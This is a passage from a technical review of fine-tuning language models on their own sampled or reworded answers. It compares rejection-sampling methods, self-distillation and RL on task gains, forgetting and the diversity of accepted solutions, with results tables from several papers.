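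But length doesn't explain the whole difference. Two people rated answers to 50 MuSiQue questions on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave the original model 2.47, the SFT model 1.83 and the SSR model 2.78. Asked in one of these questions for the county where a man was born, the SFT model named his home town, while the original and SSR models went on to find the county. On 50 familiar questions, the same people rated the SFT model slightly above the SSR model, at 3.03 and 2.95.

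SSR also caused less forgetting. Across four general tests, scores fell by an average of 16.7% of their original values after SFT on MultiDoc2Dial and by 2.3% after SSR. The largest drop after SFT was 31%, on GSM8K's word problems.

### Rewording the remaining answers

SSR still uses reference answers for every question that the model gets wrong. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, introduces S3FT, which adds an intermediate step. If the model's own answer fails the check, the model rewords the reference answer. The original reference goes into the training set only if the reworded version also fails.

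The experiments again used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The three training tasks were GSM8K, MBPP (a set of short Python problems), and a version of Natural Questions. The general average below covers four tests of knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. The original model's average was 64.6.

| Training task | Task score before training | After SFT | After S3FT | General average after SFT | General average after S3FT |
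|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| MBPP | 22.2 | 32.8 | 39.4 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 58.8 | 62.1 |

Models trained with S3FT learned each task better than models trained with SFT and lost roughly half as much of their old abilities. These results cover only familiar tasks and retention, so they don't add to SSR's evidence on unfamiliar instructions. "Generalization" in the S3FT paper's title refers to this retention.

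The model's own answers made up 30% to 66% of the training data, depending on the task, and reworded references made up another 26% to 42%. An earlier method that relies on rewording reference answers scored 54.8 on GSM8K, 35.8 on MBPP and 67.1 on Natural Questions. Using the model's own correct answers therefore added 2.1 points on mathematics, 3.6 on programming and nothing on reading.

The reading result is also the least certain. Gupta and colleagues used the original Mistral model to judge the answers on Natural Questions, and it may have favoured wording like its own. The model judged 86% correctly in a check of 200 answers.

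A later experiment on harder mathematics found more of a trade-off. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained three models on 50,000 mathematics problems. One of their comparison methods, Mind the Gap, uses the same basic recipe as S3FT: the model's own solution where it is correct and a reworded reference elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also used RL to train a separate rewriter, rewarding it for wording that the original model would be likely to produce and for variety among its versions. Each cell gives the average on mathematics, then the average on general tests:

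| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| SFT on references | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| Own or reworded answers | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Answers from the trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |
| GRPO | 12.9 / 25.9 | 19.8 / 43.2 | 13.6 / 36.3 |

Training a model on its own answers or on reworded answers protected general abilities better than SFT did, but all three models improved less at mathematics. The smallest model gained 0.5 points instead of 3.0. A model's correct solutions come from problems it can already solve, so it may have little to learn from them.

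The trained rewriter caused much less forgetting than SFT. In mathematics, it achieved about 90% of SFT's gain with the 1B model and about 75% with the 3B model, and it exceeded SFT's gain with Mistral. Its advantages included another 50,000 problems to train on and a stronger model to check its reasoning. Even so, its success suggests that an answer's wording can suit the model even when its content comes from another source.

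### Choosing answers that the model finds likely

If answers help because they are close to what the model would write itself, other models can supply them. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected answers to each instruction from several other models, calculated how probable each answer was under the model they were about to train, and kept the most probable. This method, GRAPE, requires only one pass through the candidate answers and no new samples from the trained model.

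In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 instructions on programming, mathematics and logic. They gathered answers from six larger models and filtered them for correctness, so the candidates differed mainly in style and method. The table gives average scores on programming and mathematics tests:

| Training answers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
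| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B's answers | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many random answers | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most probable answers (GRAPE) | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

Training on answers from the strongest model in the pool worked less well than training on a mixture chosen for its fit. Compared with the original dataset, tripling the number of answers made three of the four models worse and didn't help the fourth. So sampling more answers is not enough by itself, at least when the extra answers come from other models.

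A second experiment is more relevant to everyday instructions. Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 instructions from the public training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 and chose among the existing answers. On AlpacaEval 2's open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 14.8% after training on the most probable answers (GRAPE), 12.8% with random ones and 12.9% with all 1.03 million. GRAPE also beat both alternatives by about 3 to 4 points with Mistral and Qwen. AlpacaEval 2 comes from a different source than the training instructions, but the training set was broad enough to include many similar requests, so these results are evidence of better performance on new requests for familiar kinds of task.

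Answers from different models differ in many ways besides how probable the model being trained finds them. To reduce these other differences, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per instruction from a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, and trained Mistral-7B on whichever answer Mistral found most probable. Mistral's adjusted win rate was 28.1%, compared with 25.8% when it was trained on an existing set of Qwen2.5-72B's answers. The small gain fits the idea that probability has some effect of its own.

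### When a model's own answers make it worse

Zhang and colleagues found that making the training data even closer to the model's own output can lower scores. They fine-tuned a copy of a model, had the copy write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those solutions. For all three models, average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original dataset. On the MATH dataset, Mistral scored 18.2% after training on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B and 15.9% after training on solutions from its own fine-tuned copy.

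Zhang and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the copy's solutions. Errors could also be a cause. A model that solves about 18% of test problems would write many wrong solutions, which would go into the training set unless a checker removed them. Hou and colleagues got much better results from a similar procedure, but they used RL to train the copy. The results evidently depend on what the copy has learned as well as on how closely it resembles the model being trained.

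RFT can also make a model worse at the task it is being trained for. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend short videos. Each model received a user's last 64 videos and 30 candidates, all as short codes instead of descriptions. It had to explain its reasoning and then rank the ten best candidates.

Tang and colleagues first ran SFT on 11,031 demonstrations written by Gemini-3.6-Flash. For RFT, the resulting model wrote eight answers to each training prompt. The filter accepted an answer if it ranked first the video that the user had in fact watched or liked, and the researchers kept at most one accepted answer per prompt. They then continued SFT on those answers. The score is 1 when the right video comes first, falls as it moves down to fifth place, and is 0 below that. These are averages over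 400 users who were absent from training:

| Training | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| SFT | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| SFT, then RFT | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| SFT, then RL with a pass/fail reward | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| SFT, then RL with a graded reward | 0.231 | 0.277 |

RFT made no difference to the smaller model and lowered the larger model's score by 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.047. That interval accounts for chance differences between users, but not between training runs. The test used new users and a familiar instruction, so it did not measure forgetting or how the models would handle a different request.

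The filter may be part of the problem, because a model that ranked the candidates at random would put the right video first at least once in eight attempts for 24% of users. The accepted answers could therefore include many lucky guesses with poor reasoning, like those Zelikman and colleagues found harmful in their multiple-choice questions. RL with a pass/fail reward also failed to improve the 8B model, but RL with partial credit for ranking the right video second to fifth improved it. This suggests that the coarseness of the pass/fail signal caused at least some of the trouble, although the experiment did not include RFT with graded selection.

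### Fresh samples and forgetting

Chen and colleagues, whose bell-curve simulation appeared earlier, ran the most direct test of how recent the samples need to be. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models that could already follow instructions on one of three tasks: requests with checkable constraints, MMLU's knowledge questions, or the number game Countdown. After each run, they measured the average change in performance on the other two tasks, mathematics, and two safety tests.

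Ordinary SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained on all the correct ones. This is a single round of RFT. GRPO also used five answers per prompt, but sampled them from the current model at every step. Chen and colleagues trained with each method for two epochs.

For Llama-3.1-8B, each cell gives the change in points on the training task, then the average change on the other tests:

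| Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable constraints | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

SFT on MMLU produced a smaller gain than GRPO and lowered the model's performance elsewhere by 38.5 points, while GRPO caused no drop. The Countdown comparison is less fair because the SFT answers for that task contained no written-out reasoning.

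Conversational ability also fell after SFT. Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate was 41.6% before training, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU, and zero after SFT on Countdown. It stayed at 41% or higher after GRPO on any of the tasks. The loss after SFT is forgetting, though to a user it would look like a failure on unfamiliar requests.

The results for Self-SFT matter most for RFT. Chen and colleagues give exact figures for their two smallest models. These are the average points lost on the other tests:

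| Model and training task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, constraints | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, constraints | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT in three cases and slightly more in the other three. A single round of rejection sampling therefore did not reliably reduce forgetting, even though every training answer came from the model itself.

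Chen and colleagues then tried Iterative-SFT, which draws new samples at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. They tested it with the two Qwen models, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the constraint task and MMLU. It roughly matched or exceeded the task accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Iterative-SFT uses the same training loss as Self-SFT, so the difference in results appears to come from the more recent samples.

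Both methods start by training on samples from the same original model, so their first epochs should be nearly identical. The damage in Self-SFT would then have to come mostly from its second pass over the old answers, which is puzzling. That could happen if the second pass mainly teaches the model to reproduce particular wordings, but the charts don't show whether the damage comes from this or from differences in the two runs' learning rate schedules.

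GRPO differs from SFT in more than its fresh samples, so Chen and colleagues removed its other features in turn. Dropping the KL penalty changed little, except for the Llama models on the constraint task. They also tried REINFORCE, an older form of RL that doesn't compare an answer with the rest of its group. With a pass/fail reward, REINFORCE trains the model only on correct answers, much like RFT with new samples at every step. Models trained this way learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little, apart from a loss of 7.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the constraint task.

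This supports the view that fresh samples reduce forgetting. However, when most sampled answers are wrong, REINFORCE has few correct ones to learn from and changes the model only slightly. These small updates may explain some of its good retention, especially on Countdown, where it gained 7.5 points while GRPO gained 60.4.

### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting in such experiments comes from the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. With the number of epochs fixed, a smaller batch gives more updates, so a model can still learn the task at a lower learning rate.

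They reran part of the study by Chen and colleagues with ordinary SFT on the same released answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, they lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 128 to 16. Each cell gives the change on the training task, then the average change on the other tests, over three runs:

| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
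|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constraints | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, constraints | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU, the gentler settings eliminated the larger model's forgetting and increased its gain. SFT on another model's answers therefore doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. GRPO still preserved more in the 1B model, but its advantage shrank from more than 20 points to between 2.6 and 3.6.

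Joshi and colleagues took the original settings for the 8B model from the released training script. The appendix of the paper by Chen and colleagues gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times lower than the script's. The rerun reproduced the heavy forgetting at the higher rate, so the original run more likely used that one. The comparison slightly favors SFT, because Joshi and colleagues looked for better SFT settings but ran GRPO with settings close to the original ones.

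Their clearest example of the trade-off comes from training Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. One set of SFT settings gave 67.35% on the new task and an average of 54.26% on older abilities. Gentler settings gave 66.32% and 63.54%. The new-task score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question on the 97-question tool test, but the average on older abilities was more than 9 points higher. A developer who chose settings by the new task alone would probably have picked the ones that did more damage to older abilities.

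Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, which reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same task accuracy, even with ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues did not retest Self-SFT or Iterative-SFT with a full range of settings, so nobody has shown how much fresh sampling adds once the learning rate is well chosen. Gentler SFT might also have caused less forgetting in the earlier SSR experiments, where Gupta and colleagues used one learning rate and chose checkpoints by accuracy on the task they were training.

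### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses the model's own text without a checker. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues proposed it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), and Joshi and colleagues tested it against SFT. Like SFT, SDFT needs a written demonstration for each instruction, but the model doesn't copy the demonstration word for word.

The model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only the instruction and writes an answer. As the teacher, it receives the instruction together with the demonstration. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If x is the instruction, y* the demonstration and ŷ the student's answer, the loss is

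$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The teacher's parameters, θ̄, are a slowly updated average of the student's. In the car insurance example, the teacher would receive the reference answer as input and give probabilities for the next word at each point in the student's own sentence. A sentence that already made the right point would need few changes.

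Unlike RFT, SDFT gives feedback on every token of every answer, including wrong ones. It requires a model that can use a demonstration in its prompt, and it generates new text throughout training. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training with SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT.

They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B with three new tasks: chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. For each method they tried a range of settings, 21 for SFT and 42 for SDFT, and chose the one with the best sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on nine older abilities. The table gives points gained on the new task and points lost on older abilities:

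| New task | Gain, SFT | Gain, SDFT | Average loss, SFT | Average loss, SDFT | IFEval loss, SFT | IFEval loss, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 22.9 | 23.3 |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the model learned more and forgot less with SDFT. Part of the difference was in mathematics, where scores fell 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to 3 points, the best gain on the bar exam was 7.3 points for SFT and 18.5 for SDFT. SDFT was less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate, although carelessly chosen settings could still cause severe forgetting.

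IFEval scores fell more after SDFT than after SFT on all three tasks, which the averages do not show, although the difference on the bar exam was tiny. Training on the model's own text did not protect its ability to satisfy explicit constraints, even where it protected its mathematical ability.

Most of the forgetting appeared in tests that require free text. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by roughly 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer choices fell by 3 to 8. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but lost some of the ability to express it in the required form. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the same abilities in both formats.

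### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation of why models trained with RL forget less. As Chen and colleagues describe it, RL tends towards solutions with a low KL divergence from the starting model, and the size of that divergence indicates how much the model will forget. If this is right, it would explain why training on a model's own answers helps, and developers could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

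Chen and colleagues checked the claim on their two smallest models. GRPO had by far the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting on every task, which is consistent with the claim. But across all models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

The claim fit the results worst in comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT. In four of the six cases, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. After training on MMLU, for example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 with Self-SFT and 9.2 with SFT, but lost 14.0 points with Self-SFT and 11.9 with SFT. The same model lost less than a point after GRPO training on Countdown, despite a divergence of 34.9. Long answers accumulate more divergence than short ones, so comparing different tasks this way may be unfair. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison between SFT and Self-SFT on MMLU, since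 both used the same questions and the same measurement.

These figures also show why one round of RFT can do more harm than the theory of accepted samples suggests. In the rerun by Joshi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B answered 41% of MMLU questions correctly before training, so the distribution of its own correct answers was only about 0.9 nats from its original answer distribution. Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 39.3, while GRPO, which also favours correct answers, produced 4.1. The theoretical distance can't be compared directly with the measured ones, because it takes the two distributions in the opposite order. But the gap between Self-SFT and GRPO is consistent with the concern that repeated training on a fixed sample makes a model learn individual answers.

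Joshi and colleagues also tracked two other simple warning signs, how far the weights moved and how the training loss changed, but neither separated the runs with severe forgetting from the rest. A small set of tests worked better. Using only scores on MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, they chose the same settings as they did with the full set of nine abilities, for both SFT and SDFT on all three new tasks.

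## Experiments that vary how different the accepted answers are

Rejection sampling can produce many correct answers to one instruction, but those answers may be nearly identical. An experiment on school mathematics provides the main early evidence that differences between the answers matter.

### One problem, many correct solutions

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models on GSM8K, whose training set has 7,473 word problems with one written solution each. Each fine-tuned model then wrote k new solutions to every training problem at a temperature of 0.7. A program discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation.

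Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates by keeping one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations. When several solutions had the same list, they kept the one whose text differed most from the others they had selected, measured by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. They then trained the original pretrained model for three epochs on the human-written and sampled solutions together.

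These are the results for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K's test problems:

| Solutions sampled per problem | Distinct solutions per problem | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 1 | 7,400 | 35.9% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 12,000 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 15,000 | 39.0% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 22,000 | 41.6% |
| 25 | 2.93 | 28,000 | 40.9% |
| 100 | 5.25 | 47,000 | 41.7% |
| 400, from four models | 12.84 | 104,000 | 49.3% |

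The count of distinct solutions appears to include the human-written one, because a single sample could not otherwise raise it above 1. With 100 samples per problem, accuracy also rose from 41.6% to 47.5% for LLaMA 2 7B, from 43.0% to 49.1% for LLaMA 13B, and from 50.0% to 54.8% for LLaMA 2 13B. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions is the key factor in how well RFT works.

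The trained models' output also became more varied. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and counted the different calculations that led to the right answer. Models trained with ordinary SFT rarely produced more than eight, while models trained on the pooled solutions from four models reached high counts more often. When LLaMA-7B gave the most common answer among 100 samples, its accuracy was 48.7% after SFT and 61.8% after training on the pooled solutions.

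### More variety or more data

In this experiment, the number of training examples increased with the number of distinct solutions. The gain could therefore come from greater variety, more examples, or the extra training steps those examples brought.

LLaMA-7B's accuracy doesn't closely follow the number of distinct solutions. That number more than doubled between 12 and 100 samples, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The other three models gained between 1.1 and 2.2 points over the same range. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and small differences between neighbouring rows could be chance.

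Yuan and colleagues also trained on all the correct solutions without removing any:

| Model | One solution per equation list (about 47,000 examples) | All correct solutions (about 400,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 47.5% | 46.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 54.8% | 53.7% |

Yuan and colleagues got better results for three of the four models when they removed solutions that repeated an equation list, which cut the training set to about an eighth of its size. This is good evidence that the amount of training data alone doesn't explain the gain from RFT. LLaMA-7B, however, did better with the larger set. The removed solutions could still differ in wording, so the larger set also had more varied wording.

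They also trained LLaMA-7B on fractions of the data, which allows a rough comparison between sets of similar size. If the fractions refer to the 400,000 solutions, one-sixteenth is 25,000 examples and one-eighth is 50,000. Training on one-sixteenth gave 38.3%, compared with 41.6% and 40.9% for sets of 22,000 and 28,000 without duplicates. Training on one-eighth gave 41.1%, compared with 41.7% for a set of 47,000 without duplicates. The sets without duplicates did better in both comparisons, but the differences could be due to chance.

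Removing duplicates also helps keep easy problems from dominating the training set. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 95 times with the same calculation, and a hard one five times in five different ways. Removing duplicates leaves one example from the easy problem and all five from the hard one. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) cites the dominance of easy problems as the reason for keeping only one randomly chosen correct answer per question. The benefit that Yuan and colleagues found may therefore come partly from giving hard problems more weight.

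Adding human-written problems raised accuracy more than adding new solutions to existing problems. Doubling the number of human-written problems, from half of GSM8K's training set to all of it, raised accuracy by 4.7 to 7.0 points across the four models. Sampling three solutions per problem roughly doubled the training set again, but raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.7 points. Yuan and colleagues also had a model write new problems, but training on them lowered accuracy because many were faulty.

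### The model that gained nothing

RFT did not help LLaMA 33B when it trained on its own solutions. Its accuracy was 54.6% after SFT and 54.5% after RFT with 100 samples per problem. It produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions per problem, more than any of the smaller models, but only 2.78 of them were distinct. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted, memorising the human-written solutions during SFT and then mostly repeating them.

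Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the number of correct solutions per problem to 82.4 and raised the number of distinct ones to 4.77, still fewer than the smaller models produced at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model trained on these solutions, so it is unclear whether the higher temperature would have fixed the problem.

A shortage of distinct solutions can't fully explain the result. With 25 samples per problem, the smaller models had about 2.9 distinct solutions, nearly the same as LLaMA 33B had with 100 samples. Their accuracy was still 2.6 to 5.0 points higher than after SFT. The larger model may have had less to learn from its own solutions because it already solved most of the training problems reliably.

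### Pooling solutions from several models

Yuan and colleagues then combined the solutions from the four smaller models, using 100 samples from each, and removed duplicates. This more than doubled the number of distinct solutions. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose the most, from 41.7% with its own solutions to 49.3% with the combined set.

The pool had about the same effect on variety for all four models, since each had started with 5.2 to 5.3 distinct solutions per problem. But compared with training on their own solutions, the weakest model, LLaMA 7B, gained 7.6 points, LLaMA 13B gained 3.0, LLaMA 2 7B gained 2.8, and the strongest, LLaMA 2 13B, gained 0.6. This pattern is consistent with the weaker models learning from the stronger ones, although weaker models may also benefit more from any additional data.

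The pooled experiment had no control that drew 400 samples per problem from a single model. In the original experiment, each doubling of the number of samples between 25 and 100 increased the number of distinct solutions by about a third. If that growth had continued, 400 samples from one model would have given roughly nine distinct solutions, compared with 12.84 in the pool. So some of the added variety probably came from drawing more samples rather than from using different models.

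LLaMA 33B scored 56.5% after training on solutions from the four models in the pool, all weaker than itself, which was 2.0 points more than after training on its own solutions. Superior knowledge in the pool is unlikely to explain this gain, so it is better evidence for variety than LLaMA-7B's much larger gain, though it is small enough to be chance. Adding LLaMA 33B's own solutions to the pool gave 57.9%, but only 6.5% of the calculations in that larger pool came only from LLaMA 33B, compared with around 15% for each smaller model.

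The largest models showed no clear benefit. LLaMA 65B scored 59.3% after SFT and 59.0% with the pool of four, and LLaMA 2 70B scored 63.2% and 62.3%, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues describe the benefit as better generalisation of reasoning, but all of these test problems, though new, came from the same source as the training problems. Their results don't show whether varied solutions help a model follow new instructions, and they didn't measure forgetting.

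### How to tell whether two answers differ

Results like these depend heavily on the definition of "distinct". One GSM8K problem asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Yuan and colleagues list five sampled solutions that their method counts as different. Two find the pay per minute, $0.20, and multiply it by 50, but one writes 0.2 × 50 and the other 50 × 0.2. Two others calculate 12 × 50 / 60 and 12 × (50 / 60). Only the remaining solution works out the fraction of an hour as a separate first step.

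Yuan and colleagues deliberately counted solutions that differ only in order as distinct, because they wanted the models to learn that the order can change. The 5.25 distinct solutions may therefore contain far fewer distinct methods. The comparison also depends on written equations, so it would not work for an essay or a request for advice, and it doesn't check the explanation around the equations. One of the five solutions wrongly describes the $0.20 as Weng's pay per hour, but it passed the filter because the calculation and the answer were right.

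Measures of wording, such as Self-BLEU or shared word pairs, can be used on any text, but they count paraphrases as variety and can understate the difference between two methods described in similar language. Levenshtein distance has the same weaknesses and also tends to grow with text length.

Two solutions to one problem share most of their subject matter even when the methods differ, so the distances between their embeddings are small and hard to interpret. A wrong step or a digression can also increase the distance. The distances also depend on the embedding model.

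*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) counts the different final answers a model gives. This can distinguish mistakes, because two different wrong answers usually come from different errors, but not accepted solutions to a mathematics problem, which all have the same final answer.

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Researchers often use it as evidence of variety, but it also rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

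$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With eight independent attempts, raising the chance that each is correct from 5% to 15% raises the chance of getting at least one correct solution from 34% to 73%, even if the correct solutions are just as varied as before.

*Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) reports that models whose solutions differ more tend to solve more problems. This relationship alone doesn't establish that training on varied solutions improves a model, because a stronger model may produce more varied solutions simply by already knowing more methods. The paper therefore treats selecting training data by solution diversity as a separate question.

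### Random vectors as a source of variety

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a more recent experiment, increased variety by changing the model's input. A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding vector before processing it. For each attempt, the researchers added a new short sequence of random vectors to the prompt's embeddings. These vectors had the same mean and variance as the model's real embeddings but carried no information about the problem.

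The vectors mainly affect the beginning of the answer. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If there are L random vectors and n real tokens, the random ones receive a share of attention equal to

$$w=\frac{L}{L+n e^{g}}$$

where g measures how much more strongly the model attends to real tokens than to random ones. With 20 random vectors and g = 0, the share is 17% after 100 real tokens and 2% after 1,000. The model can therefore start in an unusual direction and then continue its reasoning with little interference.

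A higher temperature also makes unusual beginnings more likely, but it affects every later token too and never changes which token ranks first. On the MATH-500 test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 73.3% accuracy with random vectors at a temperature of 1. Without the vectors, its accuracy was 20.8% at a temperature of 2 and 1.4% at 3.

To measure variety, the researchers generated 300 solutions to each of 64 problems and compared their embeddings. Random vectors raised the average distance between two solutions to the same problem from 0.061 to 0.088, and the solutions formed more widely separated groups. These measurements included wrong solutions, so they don't establish how varied the accepted ones were.

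The researchers then used the method for rejection sampling with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. They selected 32,737 hard mathematics problems, which the model had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts, and had it make eight new attempts at each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the correct solutions from ordinary sampling and another on the correct solutions from sampling with random vectors. Neither copy received random vectors during testing.

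| | Ordinary sampling | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that were correct | 5.54% | 17.45% |
| Hard problems solved at least once | 23.75% | 49.68% |
| Correct solutions (calculated from the rates) | 14,500 | 45,700 |
| Average on five mathematics tests after SFT | 42.11% | 43.77% |

The original model averaged 40.26% on the five tests, so random vectors increased the gain from 1.85 to 3.51 points. The difference is reasonably reliable, since each average covers three separate rounds of data collection with a standard deviation of 0.54 points.

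The cause is much less clear, because the second training set had about three times as many solutions and covered twice as many problems. The paper acknowledges that both the amount and the composition of the data differed. Covering more problems also makes the instructions more diverse, which may well matter more than having different solutions to each problem.

Higher accuracy also seems enough to explain the wider coverage. If the model were equally likely to solve each hard problem, its accuracy would give coverage after eight attempts of 37% without random vectors and 78% with them. Actual coverage was about 65% and 63% of those values, respectively, so random vectors did not spread the successes more evenly across the problems.

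The researchers selected problems on which ordinary sampling had failed. This somewhat favoured the new method, because any method that succeeds on different problems has an advantage on such a set, even if it is no better overall. On the whole of MATH-500, random vectors left the smaller model's first-attempt accuracy about the same. The vectors still have considerable practical value for collecting solutions to hard problems. A fairer test of variety would train models on the same problems, with the same number of solutions from each method.

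### Asking for a different solution

Developers can also ask the model directly for different solutions. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian and Han, 2026), the model first solves a problem, then repeatedly receives the problem with its earlier attempts and a request for a different solution, until there are K solutions. Each training example pairs one solution with the original problem alone, so that the model learns to give any of them without having seen the others.

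Fithian and Han report more varied output and better coverage. They aim to make at least one of many attempts succeed, which is useful when a checker can pick out the correct one. A user who receives a single answer might not benefit, and could get a worse answer if the model replaces its most reliable method with less reliable ones.

### A varied training set for geometry

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used rejection sampling to train Qwen2.5-7B on geometry problems with numerical answers. For each hard training problem, they grouped the correct solutions by source and length, then chose four from as many different groups as possible, preferring those that a separately trained verifier rated highly. For each easier problem, they kept the two highest-rated solutions.

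The selected solutions differed in length and source, but neither difference guarantees a different method. One solution may be longer than another simply because it repeats itself.

Yue and Qu describe this as the most consistent improvement of the changes they tried on the 7-billion-parameter model. With the same verifier choosing among 16 answers, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 56.5% on hard problems and from 69.8% to 71.0% on easier ones. But the earlier model had been trained partly on a larger model's solutions, so the variety of training answers was not the only difference between the two models.

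The varied set showed no advantage over other versions of RFT in the same project, which are a closer comparison. On easier problems, keeping all eligible solutions gave first-answer accuracies of 60.1% and 55.7% in two training runs, while the varied set averaged 57.3%. On hard problems, a version that targeted particular problems gave 42.9% and 37.0%, while the varied set averaged 39.0%. Accuracy varied so much between runs that an effect of a few points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

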